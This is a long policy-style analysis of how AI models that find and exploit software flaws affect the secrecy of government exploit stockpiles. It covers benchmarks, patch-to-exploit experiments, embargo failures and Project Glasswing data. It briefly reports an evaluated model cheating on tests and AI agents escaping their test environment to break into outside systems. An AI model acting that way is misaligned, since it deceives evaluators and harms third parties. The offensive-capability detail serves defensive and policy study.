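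A perfect score leaves no room to measure further progress, so OpenAI also tested Astra on a version of ExploitBench built from flaws of the previous three months. Astra scored only 39.0% on that version and 42.4% on a harder benchmark called ExploitGym, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The model may have learned from public write-ups of the older flaws during training, or recent flaws may be harder because developers have already removed the easy ones. In either case, the lower score is the better guide for an agency, since nobody has published a write-up of a secret flaw.

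Some specialists doubted from the start that Mythos was exceptional. Schneier on Security's *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?* (2026) points out that the British government's testers found GPT-5.5 comparable, and that the company Aisle reproduced Anthropic's published results with smaller, cheaper models. But CAISI's scores suggest a real gap in building exploits. Aisle's work is also weaker evidence about finding flaws than it looks, because anyone starting from published results knows roughly what to look for. It is good evidence about reconstruction, and it supports Schneier's wider point that more than one company had the ability.

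The gap has since narrowed as weaker models have improved. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model trained specifically to find vulnerabilities. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the model can build complete exploits without human help. On a benchmark of flaws in browser engines, it succeeded in 12% of 410 attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic, which ran the comparison, had no obvious reason to flatter a competitor, though it did have a reason to stress the danger of open models.

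Estimates of how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones vary with the method. Barry estimates six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, while Lbath and colleagues estimate about eight months from twelve security benchmarks.

Lbath and colleagues complain that benchmarks use selected targets with reproduced or deliberately planted flaws, and that the scores don't show how much of the work on real software a person would still have to do. A score can also depend on how much help the tester gave the model. On CyberGym, a benchmark of known vulnerabilities, one older model succeeded 3.45% of the time with the least information about each flaw and 17.12% with the most, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports a score of 84.5% for GLM-5.3, which is hard to interpret without knowing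 which version of the test Z.ai used.

Models also sometimes cheat. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the security company Irregular caught the model violating its instructions in some evaluations. Real attackers wouldn't mind such violations, but a correct answer obtained by breaking a test's rules is no evidence that the model could have built the exploit.

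### Attacking whole networks

Breaking into an organisation usually takes more than one exploit. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, has built simulated company networks to test whether models can carry out an attack from start to finish.

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* starts with smaller exercises, in which a model must break into a vulnerable system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level exercises. No model had completed any of these before April 2025. It then attacked The Last Ones, a simulated network that takes 32 steps to take over, from first reconnaissance to full control. The institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to do this. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus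 4.6.

The institute's later tests show how quickly this result aged:

| Simulated network | Model | Completed |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (small, weakly defended company) | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| | Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (industrial plant) | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | none |
| | Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
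| Zero Energy (stronger security controls) | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

According to the AI Security Institute, the improved results for Mythos Preview came from a newer version of the same model, so an outsider watching only for new product names would have missed them. Zero Energy is a harder kind of test. AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that its designers planted no route through it, so the models had to find their own. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). A mistake in the set-up gave the model a head start, and OpenAI's usual safeguards against misuse were off.

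Open-weight models have also made progress. The AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares a Chinese open-weight model with one that Anthropic released in June 2026. The two models performed about equally well on three new networks, though neither completed the hardest one.

The biggest omission in these tests is that nobody was monitoring the simulated networks, and the models were not penalized for setting off alarms. Avoiding alarms matters a great deal to a spy service, which can lose the exploit if it is noticed. Irregular tested evasion separately, and GPT-6 Astra scored 52%, up from 51% for its predecessor, while the score for finding and exploiting flaws rose from 85% to 100%. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* adds that the model had no success against fully hardened targets.

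Irregular's finding about "fully hardened" targets seems to conflict with OpenAI's decision to place Astra in its "Critical" category for cyber risk. By OpenAI's definition, a model in that category can produce working zero-day exploits for "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from a general instruction. Irregular may mean something stricter by "fully hardened". Until outsiders can compare the targets, it's safer to say that Astra can break much ordinary, reasonably protected software, and that its limits against the best-defended systems are unclear.

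### Reconstructing a flaw from its patch

Attackers can work out which flaw a patch fixes by comparing the old version of the program with the new one. For a long time this took specialists days or weeks. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, in which attackers needed a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 such flaws.

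The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming visible and users having it installed. In open-source software, it begins before the official update, because developers put the corrected code in a public repository before they release the finished product. For the Firefox fixes Xiao and colleagues studied, users typically waited 19 days for the release and then had to restart the browser.

Xiao and colleagues gave several Anthropic models 18 security fixes for the part of Firefox that runs programs in web pages. Each model received the changed code, the name of the component and Mozilla's severity rating, but had no internet access and did not see the original bug report. It first had to produce an input that crashed the old version but not the new one, which showed that it had identified the right bug. It then had to turn the crash into an exploit that read a secret from a file it could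 not otherwise access. Each model had three tries at each step.

They repeated the experiment on 21 flaws in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. Microsoft doesn't publish the source code, so the models worked from the compiled programs and an automatic reconstruction of their code. To succeed, a model had to turn an ordinary user account into one with full control of the machine.

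| Target | Model | Flaws reproduced as a crash | Working exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox, 18 fixes | Mythos Preview | 14 | 8 |
| | Opus 4.8 | 11 | 2 |
| Windows kernel, 21 fixes | Mythos Preview | 18 | 8 |
| | Opus 4.8 | 15 | 0 |

Mythos Preview produced its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour and all eight in about twelve hours. Its eight Windows exploits cost $15,700 in computing, roughly $2,000 each. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. The model triggered crashes with 13 of those 14 and fully exploited one rated unlikely, so ratings based on what human attackers would bother with have become a poor guide to which flaws are likely to be exploited.

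The experiments left out parts of a real attack. The Firefox engine ran on its own, without the browser's sandbox, and the Windows flaws are useful only to someone who already has an account on the machine.

Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested the complete browser in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*. They used GLM-5.3, a model that anyone can download. Mozilla had by then begun to ship weekly updates, so the experiment also tests whether a shorter patch gap is short enough. For each of six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October 2026, the model received only information that was public on the day of release. It had up to 48 hours to build a web page that would read a file from the computer of anyone who opened it.

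It succeeded against all six. The fastest attempt took 12 hours, and a successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing once the researchers had built the test environment. Building that environment and running preliminary tests brought their total spending on Firefox to more than $100,000, so a beginner starting from scratch couldn't have repeated the work for $1,000. A criminal group that attacked every new release could spread the initial cost over many victims.

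To escape the sandbox in the most recent versions of Firefox, GLM-5.3 needed an unpublished flaw as well as the one revealed by a published fix. According to *GLM 5.3 превращает исправления в уязвимости* (2026), a Russian news report on the experiment, the model found the unpublished flaw from scratch in each case. Epoch AI reported the flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October.

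This may be the experiment's most important detail for agencies, because if a service had been keeping that sandbox escape secret, separate runs of one cheap model would have repeatedly found it. RAND's teams expected a typical flaw to stay secret for years. The experiment shows that a particular searcher can easily and repeatedly find a flaw that Mozilla's own searches missed. The runs all used the same model and much the same set-up, so they don't show that a different model would have found it too.

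Ament and colleagues spent about another $100,000 trying similar attacks on Chrome without success, though they caution that better instructions or a stronger model might work.

WannaCry's makers got a working copy of EternalBlue from the Shadow Brokers' leak. If the NSA gave Microsoft the same warning today, attackers might build their own exploit within hours or days of the patch, without a leak. Hospitals would lose most of the two months they had to install the patch in 2017, which was already too short for many of them. Flaws that let a stranger in over the network may be harder to reconstruct than the ones Xiao and colleagues tested, but it would be reckless to count on that.

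### Rumours and embargoes

In coordinated disclosure, someone who reports a flaw privately usually agrees to keep quiet while the vendor prepares a fix. This period of silence is called an embargo, and Google's research team Project Zero popularised a limit of 90 days. An embargo makes sense if few others are likely to find the flaw before the embargo ends. According to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, the security researcher Himanshu Anand argues that this and other assumptions behind the 90-day rule no longer hold.

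In August 2026 Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, described how little information an attacker now needs. Developers had shared a patch for a security problem in an OCaml project for discussion, and within about ten minutes a website was receiving requests that probed for a weakness. Fixing and releasing such a patch normally takes a week or two, according to Simon Willison's Weblog (2026).

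The probes are suggestive, but automated scanners constantly test websites for common mistakes, so some may have arrived by coincidence. Madhavapeddy's second observation is stronger evidence. His own AI agents found the flaw when he asked them to look for it and told them only roughly what it was about. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes his conclusion that he could have exploited the flaw well before the public patch.

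A rumour is plausibly enough because it narrows the search. Without one, a model looking for a flaw in a large program has to try many places and many kinds of mistake. A remark such as "there is a problem with how it handles file names" removes most of that work. The CyberGym scores are consistent with this, since success rose fivefold as the tester supplied more information. So an embargo has to hide the existence and general location of a flaw as well as its details. That is hard in an open-source project, where dozens of people may need to know and outsiders can see any unusual burst of activity.

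Embargoes are already failing. According to Lbath and colleagues, three parties independently reported the same flaw in PHP, a language behind many websites, within six weeks in October 2026, and exploitation attempts began before the embargo ended. The maintainers of Linux now ask people to treat any bug found with an AI model as public from the start, presumably because other people's models will find it too.

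Developers can't simply drop embargoes, because an open report gives attackers all the details of a flaw at once. Ament and colleagues suggest keeping fixes out of public code until they are ready to ship, and releasing them faster. They also advise against fixing several flaws at the same time if attackers could chain them together. These measures shrink the patch gap, but hiding a fix only helps until the update is released. Anyone can then compare the old and new versions, and the Windows results show that models can do so without the source code.

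### When a target catches an exploit

An agency loses some control over an exploit each time it sends the exploit to a target. Google caught only pieces of the Coruna kit in February 2025. In the past, anyone who recovered such pieces needed skilled analysts to identify the flaw they exploited and rebuild the missing parts, and many targets had no such analysts. An AI model could do much of this work for them.

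A defender may not even need a copy of the exploit to find the flaw it uses. A crash report shows which program failed and roughly where, and a record of network traffic might show that the attack arrived as a picture or a font. These clues are faint to a person, but they are at least as specific as the rumour that led Madhavapeddy's agents to a flaw. Nobody has published an experiment that starts from the traces of a real intelligence operation, so we can only guess how often this would work, though it would be surprising if it usually failed on popular software.

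When a target noticed something odd, an agency could once hope that the target would not understand it for months, and the agency might keep using the exploit elsewhere in the meantime. Now it has to consider that the target, or a security company the target calls in, may have a working copy within days. A foreign service could then use the exploit against the agency's own country, as one former NSA employee feared with EternalBlue. The safest response is to use a valuable exploit rarely and only against targets worth losing it for, but this also reduces the intelligence it brings in.

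### What attackers have done so far

Attackers were using AI well before these experiments. In autumn 2025 Anthropic reported an espionage campaign in which AI did almost all of the work, according to Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026). Booz Allen's report also mentions suspected Chinese operators who reportedly used autonomous AI against several government organisations in an Asian country by mid-August 2026. Booz Allen is a defence contractor that urges the United States to invest in AI for attack and defence, so the report's general conclusions deserve more caution than its list of incidents.

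In May 2026 Google reported that criminals had used AI to create a zero-day exploit, which the podcast Barely Possible describes as the first documented case of its kind. Ordinary criminals had mostly used n-days, which are exploits for flaws already disclosed. One case isn't enough to show how common this has become, but it does mean that agencies now compete for undiscovered flaws with people who could never have afforded a broker's prices.

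Much AI-assisted crime does not require such skill. Lawfare describes an attacker who often gave Claude only vague instructions and let it find exposed services, write exploit code and collect data. The attacker used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, which were no longer leading models when Lawfare wrote about the case. The attacker could now do the same with an open-weight model on a private computer.

In the most capable attack on record, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating in July 2026 escaped from their test environment and broke into several outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Lbath and colleagues note that the agents found and exploited previously unknown flaws over days to weeks without human direction, and that both Hugging Face and the independent evaluator METR confirmed this. The incident answers a common objection to laboratory tests, that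 success against prepared targets might not carry over to real ones.

Yet attacks in general have not become noticeably faster. Lbath and colleagues used the US government's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities to measure the time between a flaw's publication and evidence of an attack. For flaws that entered the catalogue within 90 days, the median was between 2 and 5 days in every year from 2022 to 2026. The median time for public exploit code to appear rose from 1 or 2 days in earlier years to 5 days in 2026.

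The average time from a patch to the first known attack fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to 5 days in 2023, according to Mandiant figures that Lbath and colleagues cite. For 2025, Mandiant estimates minus 7 days, which means that attacks typically began before the patch. Most of this fall came before AI systems were finding flaws in real software, so AI can't be the main cause.

Lbath and colleagues offer two explanations for the steady pace. Defenders may be keeping up, or attackers may not yet use these models widely or in ways that the catalogue records. The second possibility matters more for the secrecy of government exploits. The catalogue lists attacks that somebody has detected, and a foreign service that uses a model to rediscover an American exploit would try hard to avoid detection. The steady pace is therefore compatible with a good deal of hidden rediscovery, but it is not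 evidence of it.

### Where models are weaker

The Windows experiment has weakened the earlier view that closed code hides flaws well from AI models. The reasoning was that a model that learned from public source code should have trouble with programs it can see only in machine form. Mythos Preview exploited 8 of 21 Windows flaws and 8 of 18 Firefox flaws, a difference too small to be meaningful with so few cases and such different targets. On Windows, the model had help from files Microsoft publishes, which match parts of its programs to the names its engineers gave them, and from the patches, which showed it where to look. The experiment did not test the harder task of finding an unknown flaw in closed code with no patch to start from.

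Firmware, the software built into devices, is harder still. Makers of radios and industrial controllers seldom publish such helpful files, but testing is the larger obstacle. Xiao and colleagues let their models try repeatedly on a virtual Windows machine that crashed visibly whenever an attempt hit the flaw. Without a copy of the device or a good simulation of it, a model can still form hypotheses about the code but can't check them, so many of its reports are false alarms like those that annoyed curl's maintainer.

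Predictions about what AI models can do to industrial systems have proved unreliable. In April 2026 Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, the AI Security Institute's simulation of an attack on an industrial plant. The institute warned at the time against drawing strong conclusions from the failure, because the model got stuck in the ordinary computer network and never properly reached the industrial equipment. A later version of the same model completed the simulation in 3 of 10 attempts. Real plants contain many different machines, some decades old, so a simulation can't establish how models would perform there.

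Xiao and colleagues point out that industrial controllers, medical equipment and household devices often wait months for updates because their owners can't switch them off or have to rely on the manufacturer. A flaw that an agency keeps secret in such an unusual device may be hard for others to rediscover, but if it leaks, hospitals and factories in the agency's own country will stay exposed for longer than web browsers would.

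Layers of protection still slow models down, but what models can get past keeps changing. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that models tried and failed to get around some of the browser's defences. One was a redesign that removed a whole class of sandbox escapes, which Mozilla had chosen over fixing them individually. The redesign worked against the flaws it targeted, but by October GLM-5.3 was escaping Firefox's sandbox through a different one.

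Chrome is the best public example of a target that withstood attack by an AI model, but Ament and colleagues attacked it with GLM-5.3 rather than GPT-6 Astra, which had already exploited every flaw in the original ExploitBench. Phones are a larger gap in the evidence. Neither Anthropic's patch experiments nor Epoch AI's included a current iPhone, and brokers offer their highest prices for full access to one.

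## Whether AI-assisted patching removes flaws that attackers use

Software companies now use AI models to search their own products for flaws, and they are patching far more of them than they did a year ago. An agency loses an exploit if one of those patches fixes the flaw it relies on and the agency's targets install the patch. It is hard to tell from published figures how often this happens, because most of them measure an earlier step.

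### Found, reported, patched and installed

Suppose a model notices that the invented messaging app never checks the size of a picture. The number of flaws found goes up by one, but an agency's malicious picture still works, even after the finder reports the flaw to the app's maker. The exploit begins to fail only when the programmers release a patch, and it fails one phone at a time as owners install it. It stops working first on the phones of targets who update promptly, and these are the targets for which the agency needed a zero-day.

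Much of the confusion comes from two uses of the word "disclosed". Anthropic uses it for flaws that it has reported privately to the people who maintain a program's code. Researchers who study public records use it for flaws published in the international register, where each has a number known as a CVE. Vendors usually publish a flaw's entry together with the fix, so a published flaw normally has a patch, while a privately reported one often doesn't.

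A company can find far more bugs than are published. Cloudflare, which carries other companies' web traffic through its own servers, had found 2,000 bugs with Mythos Preview by late May 2026, 400 of them serious, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Yet Mosk lists no published vulnerabilities in Cloudflare's products for April or May. Some of the bugs may not have been fixed yet. Cloudflare can also fix its own servers without customers installing anything, and such repairs often leave no public record. An agency with a way into those servers could therefore lose it without any public announcement.

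### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 to let defenders use Mythos Preview before others had anything comparable. The twelve launch partners included Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services, Cisco, JPMorganChase and Anthropic. More than 40 other organisations, which Anthropic did not name, received access to search their own software and open-source code for flaws. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits for the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

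IBM announced that it had joined on 19 May. On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) reports that they included power, water, healthcare and communications companies, and cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency had received access. With the expansion, Anthropic said it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them and getting the patches installed.

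In the first month or so, Anthropic and its partners found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. Companies controlled from China or Russia could not take part, because Anthropic already barred them from all its models. Limiting who could use the tool created an unusual opportunity to measure what it does.

### What changed at the companies with access

Mosk, of Queen Mary University of London, collected all 176,384 CVEs published between January 2024 and October 2026 and added 720 flaws that appeared only in China's national database. In his main analysis, he compared the twelve launch partners and IBM with 267 Chinese companies, from six months before the launch to six months after it.

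A simple before-and-after count would have mixed the effect of Mythos with everything else that happened in 2026. So he estimated

log(1 + N) = a + m + β × access

where N is the number of flaws in a company's products that became public in a month, a is the company's usual level, and m captures whatever affected all companies that month. "Access" is 1 for a Glasswing company once it has the model and 0 otherwise. β therefore measures how much more the Glasswing companies' numbers grew than the Chinese companies' did. The estimate is 0.784, and since e^0.784 is 2.19, published flaws rose by about 120%. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 46% to 229%. For an average Glasswing company, which had published 29 flaws a month, this means about 36 more.

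Chinese companies are a useful comparison because none of them could get Mythos, even after the June expansion. Many also make similar products, such as phones, routers and operating systems. But they are much smaller, and Chinese law requires them to report flaws to a ministry within two days and limits what they may tell foreigners. If Beijing had tightened those rules in April 2026, Chinese companies would have published fewer flaws, and Mythos would have looked more effective than it was. Mosk found no sign of this. After the launch, Chinese companies published 62 of their own flaws a month, up from 46.

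The rise looks smaller when the Glasswing companies are compared with 26 large companies from outside China, including Oracle, Intel and Adobe. Relative to that group, they gained only about 40%, and the statistical evidence is weak. Mosk had to end this comparison in May because some of the 26 may have joined Glasswing in June. At least one of them, Cloudflare, had access even earlier, which makes the effect of Mythos look smaller than it was, though one company out of 26 can't have made much difference.

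Mythos probably doesn't account for all of the 120% either. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 to ordinary customers in February 2026, and Chinese companies were barred from that model too. When Mosk controlled for that release, the effect of Mythos fell to about 63%, and a rise of about 57% dated from February. So an agency has to worry about models on general sale as well as restricted ones.

The number of high-impact flaws rose to two and a half times its earlier level, and the number that a stranger can exploit over the network without a password roughly doubled. Flaws present in many versions of a product, a rough sign that they had gone unnoticed for a long time, rose by almost 80%. Agencies would want many of these same flaws. The increase included both memory errors that make a program crash and mistakes that no automatic test can confirm, such as a missing permission check.

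Most of the new entries don't seem to be old reports that companies had held back. The median time between reserving a CVE number and publishing the entry fell from 75 days to 22, and the average Glasswing company reported that its own staff found 32 flaws a month, up from 4.

The increase differed widely between companies. The following monthly averages are raw counts from Mosk, without any comparison group:

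| Company | January 2024 to March 2026 | June to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 100 | 592 |
| Google | 70 | 671 |
| Apple | 56 | 129 |
| Oracle (not a launch partner) | 28 | 719 |

Apple's figure rose far less than Microsoft's or Google's. Apple may have had fewer flaws to find, searched less, or published fewer of those it found. Whatever the reason, these figures give makers of iPhone exploits, the most expensive kind, less reason to worry than makers of Windows exploits.

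### Where the outside researchers went

Large vendors pay independent researchers to report flaws, and these researchers suddenly had to compete with company staff who had a much better tool. Mosk followed 7,237 of these researchers, each credited with at least one flaw in 2024. Compared with researchers who had never worked on the Glasswing companies' code, a researcher who had worked only on that code reported 57% fewer flaws in it after the launch. That researcher also reported about two and a half times as many flaws in the code of other companies outside China, and was no more likely to have stopped working.

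These percentages correspond to small absolute changes. For the 981 researchers who had done most of their work on Glasswing code, the loss amounts to about one flaw every two years, and that decline may have begun before the launch. Outside reports to the Glasswing companies still roughly tripled, mostly because new people began submitting them.

Still, experienced searchers seem to have moved to software that Mythos had not yet covered. Even a restricted model can therefore put an agency's exploits for less prominent products at risk, though the agency might have hoped they would be safe while everyone concentrated on Windows and Chrome.

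### Fewer zero-days, or more of everything else

The result that bears most directly on attackers concerns zero-days. Mosk counted a flaw as a zero-day if there was public evidence of an attack on or before the day of publication. For this he used two catalogues of exploited flaws, one from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and a larger one from the security company VulnCheck. The chance that a published flaw was a zero-day fell sharply at the Glasswing companies:

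| Compared with | Zero-day share before the launch | Change | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese companies | 1.20% | −0.85 points | about 70% |
| Large non-Chinese companies | 1.42% | −0.87 points | about 60% |

These are shares of all published flaws, and the total was growing fast, so they could fall by more than half even if Glasswing deprived attackers of no zero-days. Suppose a group of companies publishes 300 flaws a month, of which attackers were already using 4. The share is 1.3%. If the companies then publish 600 a month and attackers were still using 4 of them, the share halves to 0.67%, even though the number attackers were using hasn't changed.

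If the number of published flaws is multiplied by k while the number of zero-days stays the same, the zero-day share falls by 1 − 1/k. A k of 2.19, from the comparison with Chinese companies, gives a fall of 54%. That is most of the reported 70%, and the difference is well within the margin of error, because the 95% interval for the 70% figure starts at 12%. The interval for the 60% figure starts at about 8%.

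The Glasswing companies published about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months, both before and after the launch. Mosk attributes the falling share of flaws that were exploited to dilution, meaning that the companies published more flaws in total, and calls the decline "suggestive rather than established".

Companies publish many zero-days because somebody has caught an attack. A model finds flaws by reading code instead, so adding thousands of these flaws to the published total is almost guaranteed to dilute the share that are zero-days, even if the model never finds a flaw before an attacker does.

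Glasswing may still have stopped some attacks. These companies together have only about four zero-days a month, so even a large fall would be hard to detect. The best estimate is that the number fell by 29%, but the 95% interval runs from a 73% fall to an 84% rise. The estimate also covers only two months of access, and attackers had presumably developed most of the zero-days they used in those months before Mythos existed.

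The figures are more reassuring about the danger that patches help attackers. Every patch reveals where a flaw was, so publishing twice as many could have given attackers twice as many n-days to use against people who update slowly. Recorded attacks did not rise measurably within three months of publication, even though the number of flaws with public exploit code rose by about two thirds and a widely used system for predicting attacks scored the new flaws as just as dangerous as earlier ones. Attackers may already have had as many flaws as they could use at once.

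Outside the Glasswing companies, the records of exploited flaws are less encouraging. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that Cisco researchers found a 37% rise in additions to CISA's catalogue in a year, while published vulnerabilities rose by 105%. *CISA KEV 2026* (KBY Technologies, 2026) later counted 324 additions by 27 November, against 224 in 2025. According to *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026), VulnCheck puts the exploited share at a steady 1.4% of all published flaws. Since the total has doubled, that would mean about twice as many exploited flaws.

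However, The Next Web reports an earlier VulnCheck count that had hardly changed, with roughly 200 flaws exploited within 31 days of publication, compared with 194 in 2025. The measures differ because CISA also adds flaws from previous years, while the 31-day count includes only those exploited soon after publication. Depending on the measure, known exploitation is either rising or flat.

### What happens to a secret exploit in public records

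Suppose an agency had used a Windows flaw undetected for three years, and in July Microsoft's staff found it with Mythos and released a patch. The agency would lose access to every target that installed the update. The public register would list the flaw as one of several hundred that Microsoft fixed that month, with no evidence that anybody had exploited it.

In Mosk's data, such a flaw would count as published but not as exploited. If Glasswing had destroyed a hundred secret exploits, the exploited share would have fallen and the number of known zero-days would have stayed about the same, which is what happened. That result would have been equally likely if Glasswing had destroyed none, so the study provides almost no evidence about whether agencies have lost exploits.

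He concludes that attackers "were not using" the extra flaws. It would be more accurate to say that nobody had caught them doing so. The difference is small for ordinary crime, because criminals attack many victims and somebody usually notices, but it is large for an intelligence service that uses an exploit against a dozen people and stops at the first sign of trouble.

The count of known zero-days is a poor guide to the size of stockpiles, because an agency with several exploits for the same product can switch to another when a patch blocks one. NSO Group reportedly did this. Outsiders would see the same number of attacks until replacements ran short, even as the stockpile shrank.

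Old records could provide better evidence. Security companies keep suspicious files and logs of past network traffic, and once a vendor has published a flaw they can search those records for earlier attacks. If Glasswing is destroying exploits in use, these searches should show that attackers had already used some of the flaws that now look unused. Such discoveries can take a long time. In Chinese products, which few people monitor for attacks, the first evidence of exploitation came a median of 175 days after publication. For the Glasswing companies it usually came on the day of publication, but their own security teams do some of the detecting and are best at recognising familiar kinds of attack. Mosk's before-and-after estimates count only attacks that became known within three months of a flaw's publication, so estimates over a longer period would help.

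For now, the best argument that agencies have lost exploits rests on the kinds of flaws that companies fixed. The 13 Glasswing companies published roughly 470 more flaws a month than they otherwise would have. Many were severe, long-lived and remotely exploitable, in products that every intelligence service has reason to attack. Very likely, at least one of these flaws was in someone's stockpile. But nobody knows how many undiscovered flaws these products contain, so agencies could have lost anything from a few exploits to a large part of their stockpiles.

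### The repair backlog

Finding a flaw no longer takes much human work, but checking and repairing it still does. The clearest figures come from Anthropic's own search of open-source software, which it reports on a public dashboard. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, copied down the numbers for 22 May, and Anthropic (2026) has since updated them to 2 November:

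| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by the models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 97 | 629 |
| Installed by users | unknown | unknown |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number of unpatched ones tripled from 1,499 to 4,458. In those 164 days, Anthropic sent about 21 reports a day and maintainers released about 3 patches a day. At that pace, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the backlog even if no more reports arrived. This estimate is pessimistic because many of the reports were recent and Anthropic misses some fixes that maintainers make without announcing them.

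In May Anthropic gave both these reasons for the low number of patches and added that it was sending reports to people who were already overloaded. Serious bugs took two weeks to patch on average. Some maintainers had asked the company to slow down.

More flaws are held up before they reach maintainers. Six outside security firms check the models' findings before Anthropic reports them, though it sends some directly to maintainers without this check. By November reviewers had confirmed 6,009 flaws as real, but Anthropic had reported only 1,862 by this route. Some of the remaining 4,100 or so may have already been reported by someone else or be unlikely to get fixed. The rest are unpatched flaws that Anthropic and its contractors know about but the maintainers do not.

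An agency can't find out whether the flaws it holds are on that list. Anthropic publishes a hash, a string of characters calculated from the flaw's details, for each flaw it has reported or plans to report. The company can later use the hash to prove what it knew and when, but nobody can work backwards from the hash to the flaw.

Critics dispute how much the programme has achieved. In June, Schneier found the tiny number of patches suspicious and objected to Anthropic's refusal to release details (*Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, 2026). VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) attributes 442 CVEs to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total, and notes that attackers are known to have exploited two of them. It counts only 217 fixes, while Anthropic counts 629, and the reason for the difference is unclear. Even by Anthropic's count,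 seven out of eight reported flaws had no patch.

Cornelißen (2026) argues in *Glasswing* that some of this criticism misreads Anthropic's figures. He also points out that the dashboard leaves out all the fixes that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco make in their own products, though these fixes probably account for most of Glasswing's effect.

The number of findings that matter is also disputed. Anthropic's reviewers confirmed 94.2% of the findings they checked, but the maintainers of curl, the data-transfer program, rejected 19 of 34 published reports, according to VulnCheck. This may partly be because reviewers check whether a bug is real, while maintainers consider whether it endangers anyone. Anthropic counts a bug as confirmed even if the maintainers are unlikely to fix it, for example because users' programs seldom reach that part of the code. An agency would lose no useful exploits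 if such bugs were fixed.

VulnCheck also counts 1,654 findings that Anthropic marked as duplicates, which it calculates as 4.4% of all findings. Presumably only the 7,349 findings with a public entry could be marked this way, which would make the share 22.5%. Some of the duplicates may repeat Anthropic's own findings. But if most are flaws that other people had reported first, rediscovery in open-source code is now at least as common as it was in the Android records of 2015 and 2016.

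### Why large vendors look faster

Despite this backlog, Mosk found no slowdown in repairs in records from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes researchers' findings to vendors and publishes them once a fix is out. The Glasswing companies fixed these flaws as fast as before relative to other vendors, and he could rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Linux distributors, which package open-source programs for users, still took a median of one day to pass on fixes for flaws in Glasswing companies' software.

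These records contain only flaws that a vendor has already fixed. Before the launch, vendors typically took around 110 days to fix a reported flaw, and they had only about four months to fix the last ones reported in the sample before the cut-off. Other vendors' reports faced the same cut-off, so the comparison is reasonably fair, but it would not show a growing backlog of unfixed flaws. The Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month, while the 13 companies in the study published only about 470 extra flaws a month, which suggests that such a backlog exists.

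Large vendors still have an advantage over volunteers because they pay people to fix their code. In May Anthropic reported that business customers had used Opus 4.7, one of its generally available models, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Microsoft averaged about 100 fixes a month before June. Hinton reports that, by Cisco's count, Microsoft released 975 in September and 1,415 in October. Attackers had already exploited three of the September flaws and one of the October flaws.

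The backlog makes some exploits last longer than a high discovery rate would suggest. Flaws in open-source code are the easiest for others to find, but volunteers may take months to repair them. An agency's exploit for a small open-source library could therefore keep working long after several companies and perhaps a foreign service have found the same flaw. That is the worst situation for the agency's own country, which remains exposed even though the flaw is no longer effectively secret.

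### Too many patches to install

VulnCheck's count of vulnerabilities published in 2026, reported in Cornelißen, passed 100,000 on 13 November. Another count was slightly lower, but both were about twice the 48,150 published in all of 2025. Monthly figures rose from 4,275 in January to 17,223 in November, according to Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026). Josh Bressers of VulnCheck thinks AI searches account for most of the increase. Growth may be slowing, since November's figure was only 1% above October's.

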